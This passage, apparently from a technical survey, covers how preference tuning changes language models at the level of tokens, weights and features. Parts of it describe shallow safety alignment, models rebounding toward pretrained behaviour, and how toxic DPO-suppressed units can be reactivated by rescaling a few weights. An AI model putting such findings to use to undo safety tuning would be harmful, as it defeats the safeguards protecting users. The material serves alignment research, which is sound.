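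Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also finds that GRPO disturbs the base model's token distribution much less than supervised fine-tuning does. Because the architecture is the same in each comparison, the difference must come from the training. One likely reason is that demonstrations, unlike the policy's own samples, may contain many tokens the model would rarely choose. The reward signal also matters. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method designed for exploration. It takes tokens with base probabilities under one in a thousand and makes them the most likely choice over ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

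Changing a few tokens in an answer can have large effects. The Qwen team had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the same as the SimpleRL model's. Substituting about 29 base-model tokens per answer into the SimpleRL model's output lowered its accuracy to 8%. Many of the substituted tokens looked as reasonable to a human reader as the ones they replaced, but the model continued differently after them.

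### Why the beginning changes most

Lin and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the tuned and base models falls as the answer goes on. The Qwen team found a similar decline, followed by a small rise at the end, which they link to formatting and the decision to stop.

Tuning changes the start of an answer most, and this is especially true of refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared tuned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. Along harmful answers written by another model, the token probabilities of the tuned and base versions diverged far more at the first few tokens than later. The tuned Llama model began its own answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the tuned Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

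Those few tokens can prevent many harmful answers, because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

The formula for $\pi^*$ explains part of this, since refusals and compliant answers usually diverge at the first token. But it doesn't explain why tuning changes so little further into a harmful answer. If the reward model scores a late refusal above a completed harmful answer, the optimal policy would also raise the probability of stopping halfway. Training rarely produces this change, because a policy that refuses immediately never samples the later text. People who write demonstrations also have little reason to begin a harmful answer and then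 refuse. Qi and colleagues give much the same explanation.

Two later papers attribute more of the problem to token-by-token prediction itself. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence all later predictions, while later tokens contribute only to their own. This can't be a general obstacle, since the pretraining loss has the same structure and models learn to predict late tokens well. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues more convincingly that models learn to continue text consistently, so they are nearly certain of the next token once an answer is under way. Softmax passes on only a small gradient when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

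That mechanism depends on softmax, but different data can overcome it. If a demonstration turns from a harmful opening to a refusal, the model assigns a low probability to the first token of the refusal, so the prediction loss has a large gradient there. Changes in training also affect later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much tuning lowers the log-probability of unsafe tokens. At positions 20 to 100, a staged training schedule increased the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0. In natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token 27 times less likely, and a reduction of 9.0 makes it 8,100 times less likely. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and its method keeps the divergence high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

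Left-to-right order doesn't seem to be necessary for the pattern either. Diffusion language models can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, yet *A2D* (2025) finds that the effect of safety tuning on them also fades during generation. But these models do fix some tokens before others, so that order could still be a cause.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If tuning changes few tokens, and mostly stylistic ones, it may teach the model very little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without preference tuning. On 300 prompts, human judges rated its answers equal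 to or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

Lin and colleagues left the base model's parameters unchanged and put instructions and three well-written example answers in its prompt. On their tests, the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b prompted this way matched or beat the tuned versions. Both results are good evidence that base models of 2023 could already do much of what users wanted from a chat assistant, but weaker evidence about abilities that a judge can't assess from the style of an answer.

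Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested mathematical ability directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general demonstrations and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The general copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the general copy's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in only 0.24%. This is a serious problem for using preference judgments as evidence for the hypothesis, and a reason to be careful about tuning on them, because in this test they rewarded style so heavily that they hid a threefold difference in accuracy.

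The researchers then sorted the errors of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a little supervised training was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the format, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

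Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial whatever a model can gain by retraining only its output matrix. Such retraining reproduces much of the change in style, especially at the start of an answer, but not the gains on reasoning tasks. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues object that a network may already contain knowledge that a single matrix cannot extract. They instead use the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new parameters, and its length in bits measures how much information the model still lacked.

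Adapting a base model can take only a short program. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, while none of the three base models in the study had scored above 29.6% without help. But SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics. After its developers' full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Part of that contrast may arise because the post-training included training data for the test tasks. The program lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

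Pretraining seems to supply most of the information a model needs for many tasks, so a weak form of the hypothesis looks right. The stronger claim that tuning only affects style looks wrong. The amount of information that tuning adds is also a poor measure of its importance, since a single bit is enough to distinguish a model that refuses a request from one that complies. These conclusions depend little on the architecture, since a base model that had never seen mathematics would need a much longer program whatever its output layer.

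### Loss of diversity

Someone who asks a tuned model for ten stories may get ten rather similar ones. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) studies this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. If a model chooses evenly among four tokens at one position and is certain at the next, its branching factor is 2. A later account of this work in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that base models have many plausible options at the start of an answer, and that tuning sharply reduces the options early in the answer. The comparison covers the whole tuning process of Llama-2 and Llama-3, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

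Small changes per token compound over the length of an answer. With a branching factor of 2, a model has about a million effective continuations of 20 tokens, but with a factor of 1.2 it has about 38. Token-by-token generation compounds variety as readily as narrowing, and softmax can represent a broad distribution as easily as a narrow one.

The objective is a more likely cause. The optimal policy preserves the variety among equally rewarded answers because it keeps the ratio of their probabilities, but real reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score. Suppose two equally good stories each have a reference probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 points higher, perhaps because of its length. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that as $\beta$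 falls, the policy concentrates on the answers that are best by the training reward. It then does worse for any user whose priorities favour a different answer.

The clipping in PPO and GRPO can narrow the distribution further. With a limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before clipping stops the increase, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further. The Qwen team compared the two limits in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Entropy stayed higher with the 0.28 limit at the positions where training had changed the distribution most. The comparison used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but preference tuning with PPO or GRPO uses the same kind of clipping.

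A higher $\beta$ also preserves variety but lowers the expected reward. Gans goes further and considers leaving the generator untuned, sampling several answers and choosing among them according to the user's current priorities. In his model, this beats strong tuning when priorities vary. However, the comparison favors sampling because he assumes that the system can always find the best possible answer. Gans acknowledges that tuning may still be better when sampling takes a lot of compute or the base model rarely produces good answers.

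### Loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of events, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. The pretraining loss encourages this. If an event happens with frequency $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Expected reward has no such property. Suppose a model can't tell a large set of questions apart, and the answer is "open" for 70% of them and "closed" for the rest. A calibrated reference model gives "open" a probability of 0.7. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, "open" earns 0.7 on average and "closed" 0.3. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of "open" by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, its probability rises to 0.78, and at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.99, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

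The reward in this example is perfectly accurate, so better labels wouldn't help. The objective rewards the model for choosing the likelier answer, not for giving it the right probability. How far a real model drifts depends on $\beta$, the reward and how long training continues. The model could express doubt in words, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised correct answers that began by expressing uncertainty, so tuning may discourage that as well.

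Gans recommends estimating probabilities and applying preferences separately where possible. A developer can train a separate model to estimate how likely an answer is to be acceptable, using a loss that is lowest at the true probability. The system then applies the preferences, for example by showing only answers above a chosen threshold. When priorities change, the developer moves the threshold without changing the estimates. This works less well if people have to interpret the probabilities themselves. Gans cites a study of radiologists who overrode well-calibrated scores with their own less accurate judgments.

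## How much of the network tuning changes

Backpropagation gives every weight matrix a gradient, so preference tuning could alter the whole network. Researchers can measure how much of the network changes by downloading a model's parameters from before and after tuning and comparing them one by one.

### Comparing weights before and after

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the parameters of public models before and after tuning with seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. They counted a parameter as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001. Tuning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged in the models in their main comparison. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 95.2% in one with 70 billion. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6%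 to 15% unchanged.

Tuning changed a similar share of the parameters in nearly every matrix, so the changes were spread across the layers. The exception was the normalisation layers, whose parameters hardly changed.

The researchers then tested whether training only the changed parameters would give the same result. After a full run of DPO, they went back to the starting model and trained it again on the same data, but froze every parameter that the first run had left unchanged. The new model averaged 41.9 on five tests, compared with 40.3 for the fully tuned one, and 94.0% of its parameters matched to within 0.00001. They repeated this with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores the steps of an answer. The new model scored 72.2, compared with 69.8 for the fully tuned one, and 90.5% of the parameters matched.

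In both experiments, every parameter matched its value before tuning to within 0.0001, but that is a loose test. The learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, was 0.0000005. Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a parameter would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) from GRPO made almost no difference. Some of these comparisons use public models that may also differ in learning rate and length of training, so they don't isolate the effect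 of the data.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number, and near 0.02 they are about 0.00012. A weight exactly at one of these values has to move by more than half a gap, about 0.00006, before the stored number changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in reinforcement learning, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction.

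Many training systems therefore keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format. Small steps add up in this copy, and a weight in the bfloat16 copy, which generates the answers, changes only when its float32 value passes the midpoint between two bfloat16 values. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that each reinforcement learning update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed over 99.4% of the float32 weights but less than 1% of the bfloat16 weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights changed per step in a smaller Qwen3 model. It also estimates that the model's answers reflect the state of the float32 copy 50 to 150 steps earlier, which fits the rough figure of 60 steps.

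Two groups tested the effect of rounding directly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32, and the models performed identically but the sparsity was gone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and the sparsity largely disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also identifies the learning rate as the main factor. Reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates than supervised fine-tuning because higher ones make it unstable, so some of the contrast between the two comes from step size.

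The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss changes in the stored weights, because neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that for weights below about 0.002. When Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the tolerance almost to zero, the unchanged share fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for another, but only from 81.4% to 76.0% for the smaller Tulu model. Using a tolerance that scales with each weight, Zhu and colleagues still found more weights unchanged after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6% to 18.8%), though the contrast was less extreme than with the fixed tolerance.

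Rounding may also explain why tuning changes the normalisation layers so little. Their scale factors are often close to 1, where bfloat16 values are between 0.004 and 0.008 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000001, changing the stored value of such a factor would take at least 2,000 steps in the same direction.

The sparsity is therefore real in the stored model, but it describes the training poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that about 70% of the parameters in the PRIME run never changed during training. The float32 measurements make it more likely that training changed nearly all of them, mostly by too little to show in the stored model. The retraining experiment still shows that these small changes are dispensable, which is unsurprising because a model running in bfloat16 generates its answers without them.

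### Where the visible changes fall

Separate runs change the same weights more often than chance predicts, which would not happen if rounding merely hid a random selection of changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that other developers had trained with RLVR from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, using different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, the weights that changed in both runs of a pair averaged 58% of those that changed in at least one, compared with an expected 43% for independent runs. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than chance predicts, even between a DPO run and a PRIME run.

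Rounding can produce some of this agreement, because small weights need smaller changes to reach a new stored value, whatever the training data. Zhu and colleagues found many small weights among the changed ones, but they argue that the structure of the pretrained matrices also influences the updates. To test this, they rotated the value and output matrices of one layer without changing the layer's function, then trained the model. Overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in that layer but stayed high in the layers they did not rotate.

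The experiment shows that the pattern depends on the particular arrangement of the pretrained weights. A rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights' structure from the effect of rounding.

### Rank and LoRA

Counting changed parameters ignores how the changes work together. Any change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of separate directions:

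$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term measures how far the input points along $v_i$ and adds $u_i$ to the output, scaled by that amount and by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of nonzero singular values. Mukherjee and colleagues found average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum, so the changes, though sparse, acted in almost every available direction.

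Full rank is weak evidence of a complicated change, however, because rounding can produce it. The first matrix below has rank 1, since its second row is two-thirds of its first. Rounding its entries to whole numbers gives a matrix of rank 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank deliberately. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change:

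$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 64, $A$ is 64 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 64, so together they have about 524,000 parameters, or 3% as many as $W$. The product $BA$ can change most entries of $W$, but its rank can't exceed 64.

Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. For the matrix above, that means training only 8,192 parameters. So a change that ordinary training spreads over nearly all directions may need only a few of them.

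Zhu and colleagues also looked at how tuning changed the strongest directions of the original matrices. In two Llama 3 models, one tuned with DPO and the other with SimPO (a similar method without a reference model), these directions rotated only slightly, and the singular values stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning of other models produced larger rotations.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

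In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how strong each direction of the weight change is. They used LoRA, mostly with rank 64, in 12 settings that covered Qwen and Llama models, DPO and GRPO, and two kinds of preference data. In every setting, training made a few directions much stronger than the rest, but the weaker ones remained. In one run on a half-billion-parameter model, the three largest singular values rose from 0.0014, 0.0012 and 0.0007 early in training to 0.0170, 0.0069 and 0.0059 at the end.

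This is consistent with the finding of nearly full rank, because rank counts every direction equally, whatever its size. Zhang and colleagues instead used effective rank, which weights directions by size. It treats each singular value's share of their sum as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy, the same formula used for the effective number of answers to a prompt. Singular values of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 give a rank of 3 but an effective rank of 1.1. The LoRA changes also couldn't have been full rank in a large matrix, because the researchers had limited them to 64 directions.

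In the half-billion-parameter run, three directions clearly stood out, but the others together still made up a large part of the change, so the phrase "a few dominant directions" is a little misleading. The effective rank fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in the run and ended at 42.0, out of a possible 64.

To find out what the strong and weak directions do, Zhang and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters with DPO on synthetic tasks whose answers a program could check. One run favoured short, direct tasks and the other multi-step tasks. They split each adapter into a head (the 16 strongest directions) and a tail (the rest), and added each part separately to the untuned model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tasks in their standard wording. The trap tasks were meant to expose shortcuts and needlessly elaborate solutions.

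| Run and type of task | Untuned model | Full adapter | Head only | Tail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, familiar | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.7 | 15.7 |
| Direct, unfamiliar | 8.6 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Direct, trap | 32.9 | 50.6 | 21.2 | 31.9 |
| Several steps, familiar | 16.1 | 21.0 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| Several steps, unfamiliar | 8.6 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Several steps, trap | 32.9 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 29.9 |

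The tail alone barely changed the model, while the head alone changed it a great deal, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head is responsible for the dominant effect of tuning. But the head alone did not reliably reproduce the tuned model's behaviour. Across the three types of task, each in two wordings, the head-only model's scores differed from the full adapter's by an average of 20.5 percentage points in the direct run and 12.5 in the other. The untuned model's scores were closer to the full adapter's in both runs, differing by 10.2 and 11.1 points.

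The tail therefore matters a lot when combined with the head from the same run, even though it does almost nothing alone. When the researchers combined the head of one run with the tail of the other, the scores stayed within about 3 points of the head-only scores on average. The tail seems to work as a correction fitted to a particular head.

Training on the head alone also fell short of full training. In the run with several-step tasks, full training raised average accuracy on familiar tasks from 13.9% to 32.5%. When the researchers removed all but the 16 strongest directions after every step, accuracy reached only 19.8%. Training on the tail alone left all the average scores unchanged, perhaps because the procedure erased nearly everything the model had learned at each step. These experiments used narrow tasks and LoRA, so the head and tail may play different roles in full tuning of a large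 assistant.

### Forgetting

Learning a new task can damage older abilities because both depend on the same parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised fine-tuning models lost much more.

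The researchers then looked for a measurement to predict the loss. Because language models are expensive to train, they used a small network already trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

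Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose the network sees a 4, any even digit counts as correct, and it gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2 and the odd digits 0.2 together. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the ratio of "4" to "8", giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.22. Training on demonstrations that label every even digit "8" would also produce perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient converges to the closest correct distribution.

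Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations drawn from the closest correct distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the target distribution seems to matter more than the algorithm. This also suggests that preference-tuning methods differ in how much forgetting they cause. In the chemistry experiment, SimPO, which trained on stored pairs, behaved like supervised fine-tuning, while a simple method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. But the wrong answers in SimPO's pairs came from another model, and pairs sampled from the model itself might cause less forgetting.

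*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but finds a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Sometimes a model with a larger divergence forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues call this relation an "empirical forgetting law", which now looks too strong. KL divergence is a useful warning sign, but developers still have to test the model's older abilities directly.

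The small network in these experiments was not a transformer and had no attention, so the transformer architecture can't be the basic cause of this kind of forgetting. It requires only a network that reuses its parameters across tasks.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Further training can also undo a model's preference tuning. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), models have elasticity, a tendency to keep or return to the distribution they learned in pretraining. The theory treats a language model as a data compressor. A text to which the model assigns probability $p$ can be stored in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. There is far more pretraining data than tuning data, so when a model has to compress both, fitting the pretraining data reduces the total size most. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample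 Selection* (2026) describes this imbalance as a much stronger pull from the pretrained distribution.

The 2024 experiments support the theory's two predictions, that models resist tuning at first and that they rebound when later training opposes it. Training a model back towards an earlier stage gave a lower loss than training it forward to the next one. Models tuned on more examples of good behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster when then trained on bad examples.

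"Pull" is a metaphor here. A model doesn't drift back to its pretrained behaviour on its own while it is in use. Later training contains no pretraining text unless developers add some, so the gradient comes only from the new data. Any tendency toward the old behaviour must therefore come from the weights that pretraining left behind.

Part of the rebound may have a simpler explanation. Supervised training pushes a token's logit up harder when the model gives that token a lower probability. For a harmful token, the push is 0.5 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but 0.99 if a more thoroughly tuned model gives it 0.01. This would explain a fast initial reversal of the stronger tuning, but not why a more thoroughly tuned model should end up worse than a less tuned one.

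### Small changes in weights and in behaviour

Tiny changes to individual weights can have a large effect because matrix multiplication adds them up. Suppose a logit depends on 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and tuning changes every weight by 0.00005. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, the changes mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.003. If the signs all match, the logit rises by 0.2, which raises the token's odds by over 20%. A gradient step produces matching signs for the examples it trains on. The residual stream also adds up contributions from every layer, so the total effect can be much larger.

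Large changes to the weights can also have no effect. The compensating rotations that Zhu and colleagues used change most entries of two matrices but leave the model's outputs the same. The number of changed weights is therefore a bad measure of how differently two models behave.

Sparse and low-rank changes are useful in practice. A LoRA adapter takes up little storage, and *SparseRL-Sync* uses sparsity to reduce the data sent between the training and answer-writing systems about a hundredfold. But a model changed in either way may still lose older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models sometimes forgot a lot after small weight changes and little after large ones. A small change also doesn't show that tuning was superficial, because that depends on what the changed weights compute and how the model's answers differ.

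## What happens to features the base model had already learned

A base model learns to represent insults because its training text from the internet contains many of them. If the model stops writing insults after tuning, the tuning may have erased that representation or only changed when the network uses it. The model's answers often look the same either way, so researchers compare the vectors inside the network before and after tuning.

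### Features and how to find them

In this research, a feature is usually a direction in the residual stream. If $f$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $h$ is the stream's vector at some position, the dot product $f \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present there. A layer strengthens the feature by adding a positive multiple of $f$.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors, for example to separate toxic text from harmless text. It finds a direction that correlates with toxicity, but the network may not use this information (Naseem, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers infer what each direction represents from the texts in which it is strongest. A crosscoder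 does the same for two models at once, so researchers can see which features the models share.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders only show correlation, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test causes. In activation patching, they copy internal values from one run or model into another and measure how the output changes. In steering, they add or subtract a direction in the residual stream while the model generates text.

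### Toxicity after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. They trained a probe on a collection of 561,808 online comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. They then looked for weights that write toxic content. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its inner units:

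$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The input vector $k_i$ determines when a unit is active, and the output vector $v_i$ is what the unit adds to the stream. The function $\phi$ is GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Lee and colleagues selected the output vectors closest to the probe's direction and found that these vectors raised the logits of swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

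For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuation in each pair normally and the toxic one while a program pushed it in the probe's direction. After DPO, toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic output vectors had hardly changed. They and all the other parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their old versions, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Small changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the input vectors of the toxic units.

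Suppose the stream has a dot product of 2 with a toxic unit's input vector. GeLU turns this into 1.95, so the unit adds 1.95 times its output vector. If the offset lowers the dot product to 0.2, the unit adds only 0.12 times the same vector.

Lee and colleagues could undo the tuning by multiplying the input vectors of just seven toxic units by 10, which raised toxicity to 0.458. In the example, this brings the dot product back to 2. Multiplying by 10 can't make a negative dot product positive, so DPO must have reduced some of these dot products without making them negative. The test shows that the toxic output vectors still work. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by bypassing them, because the same multiplication would probably make the untuned model more toxic too.

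Much of the offset came from units that were inactive on these prompts. GeLU gives an inactive unit a small negative value, such as −0.16 for an input of −1. If tuning shifts that unit's output vector slightly in one direction, the unit moves the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction. A shift of 0.0001 moves the stream by 0.000016, but 30,000 such units together move it by about 0.48. The 2017 transformer's ReLU would prevent this by setting these values to zero, but it can still happen with Swish, which many current models use.

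The toxic vectors may survive partly because the gradient for a unit's output vector shrinks along with the unit's activation. Lee and colleagues instead suspected that the KL penalty kept the weight changes small. The penalty may contribute, but the share of unchanged weights stayed about the same when Mukherjee and colleagues removed it from GRPO.

### How much the bypass explains

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested the explanation on four models, using the same pairs for DPO. In each untuned model, they took the 256 units whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction and set their activations to the average values from the DPO-tuned version. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these units' activations, this change should have removed most of the toxicity.

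| Model | Untuned | After DPO | 256 toxic units patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The patch achieved 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. Counting only units that clearly promoted toxic words gave figures from 0.4% to 19.7%. The bypass occurs, but it explains a minor part of DPO's effect and fits GPT-2 best.

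DPO slightly changed the activations of units throughout the feed-forward layers. Between 52% and 58% of these units pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed it more. Yang and colleagues sorted the units that pushed less into four groups, according to whether their output vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Patching all four groups matched or exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 and Mistral and achieved 85% to 94% of it in the other two models.

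That is good evidence that the effect is spread out, but it doesn't identify a specific mechanism. The four groups contain more than half of all the units, and the researchers had selected them because their changes reduced the toxic direction. The patch sometimes beat DPO, probably because it left out the units that worked against the reduction.

A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion without using anything from the tuned models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the units by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it had with DPO, though the generated text matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less well.

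### Which layers carry the effect

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues that preference tuning acts through a few middle layers. Chaudhury tested this on the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, using 80 pairs of answers that people had ranked. The experiment copied the instruct model's vectors into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Middle layers had the largest effect, while early and late layers had little. At layer 9, vectors reduced to four directions worked about as well as the full vectors.

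This result is compatible with the finding that tuning changes weights in every layer. The residual stream at layer 8 contains the accumulated results of all the earlier layers, so copying it also copies the effects of their weight changes. A peak in the middle shows where the accumulated change most influences the output, but it is little evidence of which layers' weight changes produced it.

The evidence for a single decisive layer is weak. Chaudhury used a regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, and only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient (−0.18). Pairs on which the two models differed more at that layer tended to show a smaller gain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this difference produces the preference. The paper also describes the instruct model as the result of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference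 tuning.

Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity was larger in later layers, but they took their probe from the last layer, which favours that result. Where such changes occur probably depends on the behaviour, the model and the measurement.

### Six methods on three models

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked whether different preference-tuning methods change the same features. They tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, not from pairs of answers. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.

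For each model, a probe classified answers as preferred or rejected using the vectors at the answers' last tokens. The table compares the probe's performance with the quality of the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, as scored by another language model.

| Method | Probe, compared with the starting model | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 6.33 | 7.35 |
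| KTO | Best | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Better | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | About the same | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| DPO | Worse | 6.45 | 7.39 |
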